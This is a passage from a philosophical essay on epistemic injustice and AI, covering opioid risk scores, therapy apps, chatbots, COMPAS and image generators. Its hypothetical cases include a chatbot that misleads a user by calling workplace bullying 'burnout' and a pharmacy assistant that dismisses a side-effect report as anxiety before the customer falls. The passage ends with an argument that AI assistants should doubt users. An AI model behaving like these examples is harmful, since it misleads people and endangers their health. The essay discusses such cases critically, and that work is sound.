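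If readers believe such a text, the witnesses suffer a credibility deficit, but it is less clear that identity prejudice is always the cause. The Uyghur case fits Fricker's definition well, because the denial targets an ethnic minority and draws on a stereotype of its members as terrorists. The Parkland families came under attack mainly for speaking in favour of gun control, so Fricker could call that an incidental injustice at most, however cruel it was. Kay and colleagues deliberately widen the concept to include calculated lies, because these often exploit and reinforce existing prejudices. On this wider account, the credibility deficit arises among the readers, since a liar who knows that the witnesses are truthful does not misjudge them.

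Kay and colleagues also expect that groups who find themselves discredited will in turn place less trust in the system, the company behind it, and the institutions that should have upheld the truth. These groups may then disregard the institutions even when their information is good, as with medical advice.

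## The view that the deeper wrong lies in missing or imposed concepts

The second position on AI starts from cases like Carmita Wood's. Officials could fully believe the "personal reasons" on her form and still refuse her claim, whereas Kathryn would probably have got her painkillers if her doctors had believed her. Proponents of this position argue that an AI system can likewise treat everything a person says as true and still fail them, because it sorts what they say under concepts that do not fit. One reason to call this the deeper wrong is that trusting the speaker more does not correct it. Philosophers have described several ways this could happen, and the evidence for them is uneven.

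### Categories with gaps

The simplest case is a therapy app that works from a fixed list of conditions. De Proost and Pozzi argue that such an app cannot respond to an experience outside its encoded categories, however clearly the patient describes it. For example, an app might sort what users type into anxiety, low mood, poor sleep and stress at work. If a man whose brother died after they had not spoken for ten years reported that he sleeps badly and feels low, the app would offer exercises for both problems. But it has no category for the estrangement, which is what he wanted to talk about, so a therapist who read the record later would not learn of it.

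De Proost and Pozzi think the experience then becomes unintelligible to both the therapist and the patient. This is plausible for the therapist but less so for the patient, because someone who had words for his trouble before he opened the app still has them afterwards. He loses understanding only if he came without words and relied on the app to provide them, as many people do when they seek a diagnosis. Paper questionnaires also have gaps, but a patient can write in the margin and a nurse may read it.

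### Scores that redefine a condition

Pozzi's opioid case concerns a word everyone already has, "addiction", for which doctors have published a medical definition that they can dispute. In Pozzi's view, the risk score replaces that definition with another, made up of indirect indicators, their weights, and a cut-off that somebody chose. Pozzi calls this replacement automated hermeneutical appropriation. A patient can cross the cut-off without meeting the medical definition. The same could happen to "depression" when software infers it from how people use their phones.

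Pozzi considers this an injustice because it meets three conditions. First, the software has unearned authority over meaning, since neither doctor nor patient can amend its definition. Second, it makes doctor and patient less able to understand each other. Third, the resulting disadvantage falls mainly on people who already have little say in how others describe them, such as patients with a history of addiction. For the second condition, she cites interviews in which one clinician admitted keeping the monitoring report secret from patients as far as possible, while another would fetch it and tell patients who seemed to be lying that they had not been honest. The secrecy is closer to Pozzi's point, because a patient who does not know that the report exists cannot work out why the doctor has turned her away. The confrontation mostly concerns the patient's credibility.

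It is less clear that the software does the redefining. A number labelled as overdose risk becomes a claim about addiction only when somebody reads it that way, and in Kathryn's case a member of the hospital staff did. Another hospital could use the same number without equating overdose risk with addiction.

*Algorithmic profiling as a source of hermeneutical injustice* (Milano and Prunkl, 2025) mentions a case where the substitution was part of the design. A US health-care algorithm, which came to public attention in 2019, estimated how ill patients were from what their care had cost over a year. Black patients had less access to care and so used less of it, and the algorithm rated them as lower risk than equally ill white patients. This could happen without anyone doubting what the patients said about their symptoms. The program treated cost as the measure of illness, so it overlooked people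 who were ill but whose care had cost little. Milano and Prunkl present this as a faulty inference, but it fits Pozzi's description of appropriation at least as well as the opioid score does.

### People who cannot compare notes

Milano and Prunkl's own argument is about how people come to have concepts, a process they divide into three steps. In formation, people identify a kind of experience and perhaps name it. In uptake, the wider society adopts the concept. In application, someone recognises that it fits what has happened to them. All three steps depend on places where people can talk and compare experiences, which Milano and Prunkl call epistemic infrastructure. In their telling of Wood's story, Lin Farley of Cornell had been discussing unwanted sexual advances with her seminar students, and the term "sexual harassment" came out of those discussions. Wood understood her own experience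 only after talking to Farley.

Profiling, in which software infers facts about people from their personal data, can prevent such comparisons. Online services use profiles to choose which posts, search results and advertisements each person sees. Milano and Prunkl call the result epistemic fragmentation, meaning that people have little or no access to what others are seeing. They cite Datta and colleagues, who found that setting a user's gender to female in Google's advertising settings led to fewer advertisements for highly paid jobs. The researchers discovered this by changing the setting and comparing the results. A woman looking only at her own screen sees ordinary job advertisements, and nothing about them suggests that a man would see more for highly paid jobs.

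One can object that this woman has the concept she needs, sex discrimination, and lacks only a fact about what appears on other people's screens. Fricker's hermeneutical injustice concerns gaps in understanding, so ignorance of a fact seems to fall outside it. Milano and Prunkl can answer that their third step covers the case, since the woman cannot apply the concept to herself. But their example of failed application is different. Aimee, a character in the Netflix series *Sex Education*, is sexually assaulted on a bus and cannot make sense of it, although the people around her have the concept. Unlike the job-seeker, Aimee knows all the facts and needs help interpreting them.

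The argument is more persuasive for harms that nobody has named yet. To name one, people have to notice that the same thing keeps happening to different individuals, and personalised services hide that pattern. Milano and Prunkl also acknowledge that the internet has made it easier than ever for isolated members of a marginalised group to find each other. They do not show which effect is larger. Chatbots may strengthen the isolating effect, because they compose each answer for a single reader. If a chatbot told a thousand employees, in separate conversations, that their manager's behaviour sounded like a misunderstanding, none of them would learn that the others had received the same reply.

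### The dominant picture

Generative models can also replace an unfamiliar way of life with a familiar one. Kay and colleagues call this generative hermeneutical ignorance, in which a model erases or misrepresents a group because it lacks the cultural context to understand that group. Their example comes from a March 2023 blog post by Gurfinkel about pictures, made with the image generator Midjourney, of a time traveller taking selfies with people from the past. Native Americans and feudal Japanese warriors all beamed at the camera, and in one picture Spanish conquistadors and Aztec warriors grinned side by side. Gurfinkel compared these faces with historical photographs and with the different habits of expression in cultures such as those of Eastern Europe, and concluded that the software had given everyone an American smile.

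The prompt partly explains the smiles, since people usually smile in selfies. The pictures are also one person's selection, made with software that is now more than three years old. But the picture of the Aztecs shows the problem well. It leaves out the conquest, so a viewer who knew nothing about it would get a false idea of how the two groups met. Kay and colleagues add that complete absence is harder to notice than distortion, because there is no picture to complain about when a culture never appears. They cite a study by Qadri and colleagues, who consulted South Asian users about image generators and found both erasure and misunderstanding of the users' cultures.

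Kay and colleagues call it hermeneutical access injustice when a system gives some groups worse information than others. Their main example is a study by Kazenwadel and Steinert, in which GPT-3.5 gave lower airstrike death tolls when asked in the attacking side's language. The model was also more likely to deny in Hebrew that one of the airstrikes had happened. Kay and colleagues argue that a lower count discredits those who condemn the violence, including members of the group under attack.

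This fault is serious, but it probably has little to do with concepts. Hebrew, Arabic, Turkish and Kurmanji all have words for an airstrike and for the dead. The model supplied different facts in different languages, so the injustice lies in how the system distributes information, and witnesses may later lose credibility as a result. The connection with shared understanding is indirect. Two readers who ask the same question in different languages get different answers, and each may then think the other is lying. Kay and colleagues expect such differences to isolate groups from one another, much as Milano and Prunkl expect personalised feeds to do.

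Mollema (2025), in *A taxonomy of epistemic injustice in the context of AI*, predicts a more lasting effect, which he calls generative hermeneutical erasure. He draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein, who compared our most settled beliefs to hinges because they have to stay in place for our questions and doubts to turn on them. Different cultures have different hinges. Mollema argues that language models learn mostly from Western text and present what they have learned as if it belonged to no particular culture. As people rely on these models to learn and look things up, statistically rare concepts fall out of use, until a community can no longer explain its experience as it once did. He accepts that cultures have much in common, and that a model will explain a fuel gauge equally well to everyone, but erasure affects what is particular to each culture. This is a forecast about decades of use, and testing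 it would require following how communities speak over time. For one of his examples, censorship is a far more likely cause than a shortage of text. When reporters asked the Chinese model DeepSeek who the dissident artist Ai Weiwei was, it replied that it could not answer, and Ai is too famous for a shortage of text about him to explain the refusal.

### One experience in two vocabularies

Mental health provides the clearest example of the harm a change of vocabulary can do. *Machine learning for mental health diagnosis* (Pozzi and De Proost, 2024) responds to an article by Ugar and Malele about diagnostic software in sub-Saharan Africa. That article discusses three South African terms. Ufufunyane is a form of spirit possession that people often attribute to sorcery. Ukufa kwabantu, roughly "illness of the people", covers conditions that many Zulu speakers regard as particular to Africans.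 Ukuthwasa is the process by which ancestors call someone to become a healer. Its signs can include vivid dreams, voices, social withdrawal and unexplained pains, and the accepted response is to train under an established healer.

Imagine a young Xhosa woman who writes to a mental health app. For three months, she says, her late grandmother has appeared in her dreams and called her name while she is awake. She has stopped seeing her friends, and her shoulders ache. Her aunt thinks it is ukuthwasa, meaning that something demanding but honourable may be beginning. The woman wants to know how to tell whether her aunt is right, and she worries about what the training would cost and whether she would have to leave her job.

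An app built on psychiatric categories can treat all of this as accurate. It records hallucinations, social withdrawal and bodily complaints lasting three months, returns a high probability of psychotic illness, and advises her to see a psychiatrist. It leaves out only the word "ukuthwasa", but her question depended on that word. She gets no answer about her aunt's opinion, the training or the job. If the record includes the aunt, who could have helped her find a teacher, it lists her as a relative with a mistaken belief. The woman may also start to think of herself as sick. Pozzi and De Proost stress this effect because a diagnosis strongly influences how patients understand themselves.

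The advice to see a psychiatrist may still be good. Hearing voices can be the start of an illness that needs treatment, and someone can have that illness while her community also sees her as called. The position is compatible with accepting the diagnosis and requires only that she could have received the advice along with an answer to her question.

Some invented figures show how much a missing concept can matter even to a hearer who believes everything. Suppose the app considers two explanations, illness with a starting probability of 10% and ordinary strain with 90%. People give an account like hers in 50% of cases of illness and 1% of cases of strain. Bayes' rule then puts illness at 85%:

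(0.10 × 0.50) / (0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.01) = 0.85

Now add a third explanation, an episode that her community would recognise as ukuthwasa and that training would resolve. A hearer can give this a probability without believing in ancestors. Let it start at 10%, which reduces strain to 80%, and let 80% of such episodes produce an account like hers. Illness falls to 36%, and ukuthwasa comes out at 58%:

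(0.10 × 0.50) / (0.10 × 0.50 + 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.01) = 0.36

Both calculations assume that her account is accurate. The app assigns illness a much higher probability only because it had no other explanation that fitted. The calculation also assumes that only one explanation can be true. In fact several could be, but an app that returns a single label makes the same assumption.

### Missing concepts and unused ones

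A chatbot built on a large language model has no such list. Its training data usually includes something about ukuthwasa, and it can explain the word when asked. This weakens the position in its original form, because a system cannot lack a concept that it can define on request. The remaining charge is that the chatbot has the concept but does not use it.

Pozzi and De Proost had already described the problem in these terms. They point out that the people in Ugar and Malele's examples have worked out their own ways to make sense of their experience, but the designers of diagnostic software ignore them because they assume that everyone understands mental health in the same way. That makes the problem contributory injustice in Dotson's sense.

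Mollema makes the same point with concepts from the Akan people, who live mainly in Ghana. Okra is what gives life to the body, and sunsum is an unseen principle that activates a person. Mogya is blood as the source of a human being's social nature, and ntoro is a spiritual inheritance from the father. In July 2025 Mollema asked ChatGPT what gives life to the body, what drives a person, why humans are social beings and how fatherhood shapes children. None of the answers used the Akan terms. He grants that a model can define them, but thinks this is beside the point because it will not use them unprompted.

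Mollema's test had only four questions, and he reports no comparison trial in an Akan language or with a user who had mentioned being Akan. The answers therefore show how ChatGPT responds to an English speaker who has said nothing about their background, and most such people would find a reply about okra puzzling. Mollema says that ChatGPT should not answer in Akan terms by default, so it is hard to say what it did wrong here.

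A study by Atari and colleagues, which Mollema describes, gives better evidence of a default. It compared GPT's answers with those of people in many countries on measures of values, trust, religion and style of thinking. One task asks which two of three things belong together. Given bread, lettuce and an oven, someone who thinks in categories pairs the bread with the lettuce, since both are food, while someone who thinks in terms of use pairs the bread with the oven. ChatGPT strongly favoured categories, as people in Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic countries do. Across the measures, its answers were closest to those from a group that included the United States, Canada, Great Britain, Australia, Germany and the Netherlands. The comparison with human samples shows a real leaning, at least in GPT models that OpenAI has since replaced, but it doesn't show that the leaning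 wrongs anyone. Pairing bread with lettuce is harmless, and Mollema extrapolates from this result in suggesting that the same leaning matters greatly in religion, morality and politics.

The earlier figures show why an unused concept is less harmful than a missing one. Suppose a chatbot includes ukuthwasa among its possible explanations but starts it at only 0.5%, because most of its training text about voices comes from psychiatry. The woman's account raises ukuthwasa to just 6% and leaves illness at 79%. She then adds something that is 20 times as likely in a case of ukuthwasa as in the others, perhaps that several elders have independently recognised the signs. This raises ukuthwasa to 58%, which is where a better-informed hearer would have started. The same remark makes no difference to the app with the fixed list, which still puts illness at 85%. She can change the chatbot's conclusion,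 though she has to do extra work that a user with a more familiar problem does not.

This suggests that a system should work with a concept once a user has brought it up, which is a more reasonable demand than changing the default for everyone. A system that guessed people's beliefs from their names or language would often be wrong and would insult many of them. A chatbot can answer the question about ukuthwasa and also explain why a psychiatrist might be worth seeing. If it instead defines the word politely and goes back to symptoms in its next message, it has not taken up the concept the user offered, and her complaint would be the one that Dotson describes.

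Dotson's definition also requires that people ignore a concept wilfully. It is hard to see how a statistical leaning could be wilful, so the charge seems to apply to developers instead. Kay and colleagues make this charge against developers when they suggest that people in powerful positions may fail to notice or correct such faults even after seeing the evidence. A company that has received complaints about its diagnostic vocabulary and does not change it fits the definition better than one that has never heard of the problem.

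Concepts may still be missing altogether in languages with little presence online. *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* (Khanna and Li, 2025) compares the strength of 7,613 languages in daily life with their presence on the internet. It measures strength by the number of first-language speakers and by a standard scale of whether parents pass the language on and institutions use it. To measure online presence, it combines counts from Wikipedia, a catalogue of language archives, the dataset and model sharing site Hugging Face, and Common Crawl, an archive of web pages used to train models. Javanese has more than 69 million speakers but very little material on these platforms, while Icelandic, with about 320,000 speakers, has a disproportionately large amount.

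Khanna and Li class 27% of languages, or about 2,000, as "Invisible Giants", which are above the median for strength and below it for online presence. They write in their abstract that these languages have millions of speakers, but that cannot be true of most of them, because only a few hundred languages in the world have even one million. The study also measures what is on the internet, which is only an indirect guide to how well a model serves someone who writes in Javanese, though it does identify where a real gap is most likely. Khanna and Li add that gaps can affect concepts from outside a community as well as its own, since a model whose isiZulu training text has no terms for dinosaurs or evolution will be of little use for discussing science in isiZulu.

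The two faults need different remedies. More training text, or a model built for a particular country or region, may help when a language is barely represented. Mollema mentions such projects in the Netherlands, Chile, Sweden and Southeast Asia. Adding text will do less for a concept the model can already define, because the new text may improve the definition without making the model more likely to use the concept.

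### Words for people who lacked them

Language models might also reduce hermeneutical injustice by giving people words for what they have been through. Kay and colleagues, despite charging the models with ignorance, suggest that a chatbot could offer a user alternative interpretations of an experience, find similar stories in history, or pass on accounts from other users who have agreed to share them. They do not think this can replace the gatherings in which marginalised groups work out their concepts together, but they think it could help someone cut off from such a group. They offer this as a possibility and give no evidence from users.

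Part of their reasoning conflicts with their earlier argument. They had attributed hermeneutical ignorance to models' lack of bodies and cultural history. Here they suggest that these same differences from humans make models less likely to follow our existing concepts, "for better or worse". They blame fine-tuning, the later training that turns a raw model into an obedient assistant, for replacing a variety of voices with a single supposedly neutral one. If that is right, developers have more control over the problem than the first explanation implies, because they can change fine-tuning far more easily than they can give a model a body.

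Of Milano and Prunkl's three steps, a chatbot is likely to help most with application. If a woman today described an experience like Carmita Wood's to a chatbot, it would very probably suggest the term "sexual harassment", and it could then explain how to word a claim for unemployment insurance. Aimee might have found such a conversation easier than telling a friend. A chatbot could also help with uptake by explaining ukuthwasa to a psychiatrist who is about to see a patient from a Xhosa family.

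Forming a new concept is a different matter. In the early 1970s little or nothing was in print under the name "sexual harassment", so a model trained on the text of that time could have drawn only on ideas such as flirtation, bad manners and personal reasons. The new concept came from women who told one another about their experiences and found them alike. A company that stores millions of private conversations might detect such a pattern before any user could. But users would depend on the company to look for it and tell them, unless it let them share their experiences with one another, as Kay and colleagues propose.

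People who lack a word for their experience are also badly placed to judge one that a chatbot gives them. A man who cannot explain why he dreads going to work may be relieved when a chatbot tells him he has burnout, and may repeat this to his doctor. A colleague would have told him that their manager bullies everyone. He has then willingly accepted an imposed concept, and neither he nor his doctor has any obvious reason to question it. Counting how many users felt understood would not distinguish his case from one where the chatbot found the right word. Checking whether users still used the chatbot's term after talking to other people with the same experience would be more informative.

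## The view that only people and institutions can commit the injustice

Those who hold the third position think that only people and institutions can commit the injustice. They can accept nearly all the criticism of risk scores and chatbots, but they compare AI systems to a faulty thermometer, which can mislead a nurse about a patient's fever without wronging the patient. If a chatbot tells a man that he has burnout when his manager is bullying him, they would say that the chatbot misleads him but does not do him an injustice.

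### The argument and its gap

The argument starts from Fricker's definition of testimonial injustice and has four steps:

1. Testimonial injustice needs a hearer who judges how credible a speaker is.
2. That judgement must come from prejudice.
3. An AI model has neither beliefs nor prejudices, so it cannot make such a judgement.
4. The wrong therefore belongs to the people and institutions that build the model, buy it and obey it.

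A risk score seems to involve no beliefs. The software adds up weighted factors, and any opinion about the patient's honesty is the doctor's. A chatbot is a harder case because it can reply that a user's story seems unlikely, which would express disbelief if a person said it. Someone who thinks a belief is whatever plays the right role in producing behaviour might say that the chatbot disbelieves the user.

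The prevailing view in the philosophy of testimony is that machines cannot testify. Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, gives the usual reasons, which are that a machine has no intentions, cannot be assessed as a responsible agent, and cannot betray anyone's trust. Freiman quotes Sanford Goldberg's point that when a computer gives out false information, we blame the programmer or our own use of the program, not the computer. These arguments concern machines that speak, but the one about responsibility applies equally to machines that receive reports. If we cannot hold a computer responsible for making a false statement, it is hard to see how we could hold it responsible for rejecting a true one.

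A further difficulty is that Fricker thinks a prejudice often resists evidence because the person has an emotional stake in its being true. A juror at Tom Robinson's trial may need to believe that black men lie, because his own standing in the town depends on it. A model might keep discounting a certain kind of speaker whatever evidence the speaker supplied, without having any such stake. Whether a model can be prejudiced therefore depends on whether prejudice is a pattern of response or a motive. Testing how a model responds to evidence of a speaker's reliability can reveal only the pattern.

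Even if the first three steps are right, the fourth does not follow, because showing that the model is not the wrongdoer does not show that anyone else is. The developer may have tested the model carefully, the hospital may have bought it in good faith, and the doctor may have followed the guidelines. Philosophers call it a responsibility gap when an AI system's decision wrongs somebody and no human meets the conditions for blame. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio (2026), in *Epistemic Justice as a Condition for Meaningful Human Control Over Medical AI*, treat such gaps as a central danger of medical software.

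### Whether a machine can fail to recognise someone

In *The Talented Mr Ripley*, Dickie's father, Herbert Greenleaf, dismisses Marge Sherwood's suspicions as female intuition. Crawford (2021), in *Testimonial Injustice and Mutual Recognition*, asks what is wrong with this apart from its consequences. Fricker answers that a prejudiced hearer treats the speaker as a mere source of information rather than as someone who can give and weigh reasons. Crawford doubts that Greenleaf does this. The stereotype that makes such a man distrust a woman on matters of fact may well make him trust her judgement about people's feelings. Using someone as a source also doesn't necessarily wrong them. A traveller who overhears a fellow passenger discussing the weather at their destination, and decides from that whether to book a cab, does the passenger no wrong.

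Crawford's objection matters for software because a scoring system can treat people only as sources of data. If Crawford is right, treating people this way does not by itself wrong anyone. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio similarly see little problem with software that reads medical scans, where the patient's own account may matter less.

Crawford's alternative comes from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who holds that an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle that permitted it. Suppose a principle allowed prejudiced hearers to discount what women say because of their prejudice. Sherwood has a strong reason to reject it, because if men like Greenleaf generally followed it, women could not take part in the exchange of reasons through which people test their beliefs and develop a stable sense of who they are. Greenleaf could object to a principle forbidding the prejudice, since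 correcting an ingrained habit takes mental effort, but his reason is much weaker than hers. He therefore cannot justify his response to her. On Crawford's account, he has failed to recognise her as someone with a say in the terms on which they deal with each other.

An AI system cannot stand in this relationship, because it has no claims of its own to weigh against the user's and cannot owe her a justification. In one sense, then, it cannot fail to recognise her. But a duty to recognise someone can also go unmet because nobody is there to fulfil it. Suppose a hospital has always let patients dispute a decision with a nurse, and it then replaces the nurse with software. The hospital still owes those patients a hearing but no longer gives them one, so the failure is the hospital's. With a free general-purpose chatbot that nobody offered as a substitute for a human listener, it is harder to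 identify anyone who owed the user a hearing.

Crawford's account makes it easier to charge institutions with epistemic injustice than Fricker's does, because it assesses general principles rather than states of mind. Crawford says that even if Greenleaf sincerely insisted he was only responding to an irrational woman, this would make no difference to whether he wronged her. A hospital rule to refuse opioids above a certain score, whatever the patient says, is also a principle, and patients can ask whether they could reasonably reject it. They would point to untreated pain and being excluded from the decision, while the hospital would point to the overdoses it hoped to prevent. The patients' objection would be much weaker if the rule let them explain an unusual score.

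### Injustice without a guilty hearer

One reply to the third position is that an injustice does not need a culprit. In the master's thesis *Testimonial Injustice and the Puzzle of Hearer Culpability*, Agarwal (2025) asks how Fricker can blame hearers for stereotypes that bypass conscious thought. A possible answer is to blame them for earlier habits, such as never questioning what they had heard about a group. Agarwal argues that this doesn't cover every case, and that some speakers suffer testimonial injustice even though no hearer is culpable. Agarwal proposes redefining testimonial injustice to include wider social structures, as hermeneutical injustice already does, and treating culpability as a matter of degree.

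If this is right, patients can say they have suffered an injustice without finding anyone at fault. But Agarwal's innocent hearers still have beliefs, which stereotypes have shaped. The innocence of some human hearers does not justify the further step of dropping the requirement of a hearer.

The third position can accommodate this point, as an example from Fricker's later work shows. *Epistemic Injustice and Data Science Technologies* (Symons and Alvarado, 2022) retells the example, in which one person deceives a hearer to damage a speaker's credibility. The hearer then harms the speaker, though the hearer may be blameless. If a misleading score replaces the liar, the doctor who trusts it is the one who discredits the patient, even if most of the blame lies with whoever produced or imposed the score.

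### Prejudice against what is said

The requirement of prejudice may also be looser than Fricker supposed. In Oscar Wilde's *The Picture of Dorian Gray*, Dorian tells Lord Henry that he loves an actress, Sibyl Vane, and that she is a genius, and Lord Henry answers that no woman is a genius. He has nothing against Dorian, who is a man and his friend, but his contempt for women makes the claim seem absurd. Emmalon Davis, Robin Dembroff and Dennis Whitcomb call this content-based injustice. Davis counts it as testimonial injustice, while Dembroff and Whitcomb place it in the wider category of epistemic injustice.

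Lowe (2024), in *Testimonial Injustice and the Ideology Which Produces It*, sides with Davis and argues that Fricker misread her own main example. Mayella Ewell says she offered Tom Robinson a nickel for the job, while he says he did it for nothing. The detail has no direct bearing on his guilt. Lowe thinks Ewell lies about it because the jury would find it incredible that a black man had helped a white woman out of kindness. A juror could overcome every prejudice about whether black witnesses tell the truth and still believe the town's stories about how black men behave. He would listen respectfully to Robinson, find his account far-fetched, and convict him.

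In Bayesian terms, this juror gives the report its proper weight, but prejudice has lowered the juror's prior. A language model could go wrong in the same way, because its estimates of what usually happens come from what people have written. Suppose a police force uses a model to rank reports by plausibility, and a neighbour reports that the woman next door is beating her husband. If the training text understates how often this happens, the model may rank the report too low, whoever the neighbour is. An audit that changed only the neighbour's name, sex or race would not detect this error.

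Lowe accepts that content prejudice is very common and that many instances hardly matter. Giving a report a credence of 0.60 when it deserves 0.65 does not significantly wrong the speaker. Automation can make this error more serious. If the police follow up only on reports that a model scores 0.63 or higher, they will ignore every report that deserves 0.65 but gets 0.60. Human officers would use different thresholds, so the same small bias would change only some of their decisions.

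A defender of the third position can reply that the prejudice belongs to the people who wrote the text, and that an encyclopedia may contain the same distortion without being prejudiced. The comparison is imperfect because an encyclopedia does not assess the reports people make, as the model does. Content-based injustice therefore weakens the claim that a model cannot have the kind of bias that matters, though it doesn't show that the model has a motive or owes anyone a fair hearing. Lowe argues that hearers cannot cure content prejudice by examining their attitudes to particular speakers and have to criticise the ideology around them. For a language model, developers have to do that work by choosing its training text and checking which kinds of true story it rates as implausible.

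### Glenn Rodriguez's parole

Symons and Alvarado give technology itself a larger role. They build much of their argument on the case of Glenn Rodriguez, a New York prisoner whose record showed him to be a model of rehabilitation. The parole board refused to release him, citing his score from COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions). The score relies partly on a standard survey, in which the prisoner answers some questions and an evaluator answers others. The company that makes COMPAS treats the weight of each answer as a trade secret.

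Rodriguez partly overcame the secrecy by comparing his answers and score with those of other prisoners. Prisoners with otherwise similar records had better results, and he concluded that one survey question was probably responsible for his. He took this evidence to the supervisor whose job was to give reasons for or against his parole. The supervisor agreed and wrote to the prison system and the people in charge of COMPAS, urging them to reassess the score, but the letter had no effect. Rodriguez had little legal recourse either. Symons and Alvarado quote the legal scholar Rebecca Wexler, who explains that a defendant seeking privileged evidence often has to convince a judge that it could be necessary to his case, which is hard to do before he has seen it.

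Symons and Alvarado say that Rodriguez suffered a hermeneutical injustice, because secrecy kept him from understanding how the system had judged him. They say the supervisor suffered a testimonial harm, because his word counted for less than the score. The first label fits poorly, since Rodriguez had the concepts he needed and lacked only a formula. The case also doesn't prove that the score was wrong, and Symons and Alvarado admit in a note that outsiders cannot tell whether the question caused the result. But neither Rodriguez nor the board that relied on the score could find out, and it was Rodriguez who stayed in prison because of it. Alvarado says in the University of Oregon's *UO data ethicist cautions against overreliance on algorithms* that opaque technology lowers decision-makers' standing as knowers, as well as that of the people they judge.

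None of this depends on identity prejudice. Symons and Alvarado think journalists used a faulty method when they accused COMPAS of bias against black defendants. By their own definition, a person suffers epistemic injustice when others wrongly lower their standing as a knower because of a marginal or subordinate position, which can happen even to a professor. In their hypothetical example, a university dean must decide whether to make an offer to keep an art historian whom a rival university wants to hire. Her head of department says losing her would be a serious blow, but the dean's analytics software reports that her departure would not affect the university's reputation, and the dean makes no offer. Such software often gives little weight to exhibition catalogues, which matter in art history, and relies heavily on citation counts, which matter less there than in engineering.

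To show that this is unjust, Symons and Alvarado replace the software with a consultant who knows nothing about art history and works from a checklist and a calculator. A dean who took the consultant's score over the department head's expert opinion would plainly treat the department head unjustly. The comparison supports the third position more than Symons and Alvarado may intend, because the dean commits the injustice in both versions. The software still makes a difference because its criteria are secret, whereas the department head could ask the consultant which criteria he had used and suggest better ones.

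Symons and Alvarado reply to technologists who say that technology is innocent in itself. A loaded gun is innocent too, they argue, but bringing one into a bar fight changes how much harm people do, and a knife would change it differently. The example shows that a tool's features help explain an injury, but not that the tool shares the blame, since we don't hold the gun responsible.

Elizabeth Anderson's work raises a harder problem for the third position. In 2012 she urged philosophers to ask what makes institutions, not only individuals, epistemically just. A parole board's rules can silence prisoners even if every member means well. Symons and Alvarado think technologies can also be more or less just. Those who hold the third position accept that institutions can commit injustice, although an institution does not have a mind in the way a person does, so they cannot excuse software merely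 because it has no mind. The better reason to distinguish institutions from software is that an institution can answer for what it does. A parole board has members who can hear an appeal, change a rule and release a prisoner. COMPAS is more like one of the board's procedures, so the board can be unjust in using it.

### Who answers for a score and who answers for a chatbot

Many proposals for safer AI require a human "in the loop" who can overrule the software. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio argue that this is not enough for meaningful human control. On the theory they adopt, the whole system of software, staff and rules must respond to the relevant reasons of the people involved. At least one person must also understand what the software can do and accept moral responsibility for how it behaves. Epistemic injustice prevents people's reasons from affecting the outcome. If a hospital sends a patient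 home before she can explain her opioid score, her explanation cannot influence the decision, even if doctors were free to overrule the software.

Pozzi and Santoni de Sio describe three ways in which patients' reasons go unheard. Staff may treat data as a replacement for what a patient could tell them. A patient whom doctors have dismissed many times may lose the confidence to explain herself. Other patients could explain but smother their testimony, and Pozzi and Santoni de Sio say that nobody needs to inflict this injustice directly. This counts against the first step of the third position's argument, because a patient who stays silent gives hearers nothing to judge. The hospital can still be responsible for teaching her that speaking is useless.

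When a doctor obeys an opioid score, several parties share responsibility. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio stress the legal pressure to prescribe cautiously. Liability normally encourages professionals to take responsibility, but here it gives them a reason to avoid it. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio still don't think tracing responsibility back to lawmakers is enough, because lawmakers cannot answer for what happens between a particular doctor and patient. They want doctors to have meaningful control.

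Doctors face legal pressure over what they prescribe, but the law does not require them to think that a patient is lying. A frightened doctor can still ask the patient about the score, believe the answer, refuse the drug and explain why. The doctor is therefore responsible for failing to ask or listen, and legal pressure is a much better excuse for refusing the drug than for disbelieving the patient. The hospital and lawmakers are responsible for the pressure, and the company is responsible for any claim that its score shows more than it does.

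Suppose a pharmacy chain uses an AI assistant to answer customers at night. A woman writes that she has felt dizzy when standing up since she started a new medication. The assistant suggests that she is anxious and recommends breathing exercises. No human reads the exchange, and the next morning she falls. Under Fricker's definition, this may not be testimonial injustice, because no person heard her report and discounted it.

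Pozzi (2025), in *Dimensions of Algorithmic Injustice in Medicine and Healthcare*, would still count a case like this as an injustice if the assistant failed to recognise the woman as a source of knowledge, as Pozzi thinks mental health chatbots do with underserved groups. She also thinks that part of the wrong can lie in how much power people give a system over decisions. But several of the remedies she discusses need a clinician, such as training in epistemic humility (questioning one's own claim to authority) and asking doctors to reach their own conclusion alongside the software's. At the pharmacy, people have to exercise any control earlier, for example by setting a rule that every report of a side effect goes to a pharmacist.

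The pharmacy chain and the developer are responsible for the wrong, and how much they are to blame depends on what they knew or could have found out. If tests had shown that the assistant attributed women's side effects to anxiety, releasing it unchanged would be seriously wrong. If nobody had run such tests, that would be negligence. If careful tests had found nothing, the reply might be an innocent error. On Crawford's account, the customer could also object to the pharmacy's policy of letting software alone handle reports of side effects. Her objection is strong if passing the message to a pharmacist would have been easy, and weaker if the only alternative was no service at night.

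Crawford distinguishes being harmed, a setback to one's interests, from being wronged, treatment one had a right not to receive. The woman's fall hurts as much whether a person or a program dismissed her report. Either dismissal may also make her doubt her own judgement, though a customer who thinks of the assistant as a mere tool may feel less insulted than a patient whose doctor calls them a liar.

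The choice of position matters more for blame and redress. A doctor can apologise, correct the patient's record and listen properly next time. A developer can change the model for every user, and a parole board can decide a case again without the score. Blaming the model would let all of them avoid these duties, and Symons and Alvarado warn that opaque systems already let authorities shift responsibility in this way. But blaming only culpable people could leave the woman with nothing if everyone had been careful. Redress need not depend on blame, though. Many countries make manufacturers compensate people injured by defective products even if nobody can prove negligence, and a similar rule could cover the pharmacy's assistant.

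## The view that doubt is often warranted and credulity is the greater danger

A man tells the pharmacy chain's night-time assistant that his wife has collapsed and the paramedics need a list of her medicines. If he is telling the truth, a quick answer could save her life. But he could be a former husband who wants to know, before a custody hearing, whether she takes antidepressants. The assistant receives the same words in either case. People who hold the fourth position think it is more dangerous for the assistant to believe him than to doubt the customer who felt dizzy.

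### The case for doubt

Even Pozzi, who criticises opioid risk scores, accepts that disbelieving someone for a valid reason does not wrong them. Sceptics add that an AI assistant often has little reason to put much trust in a user's report. A pharmacist can ring the number on a patient's file, while a chatbot usually has only the text of the message. Some users lie, and many more are sincerely wrong about a dose, a date or what a doctor told them.

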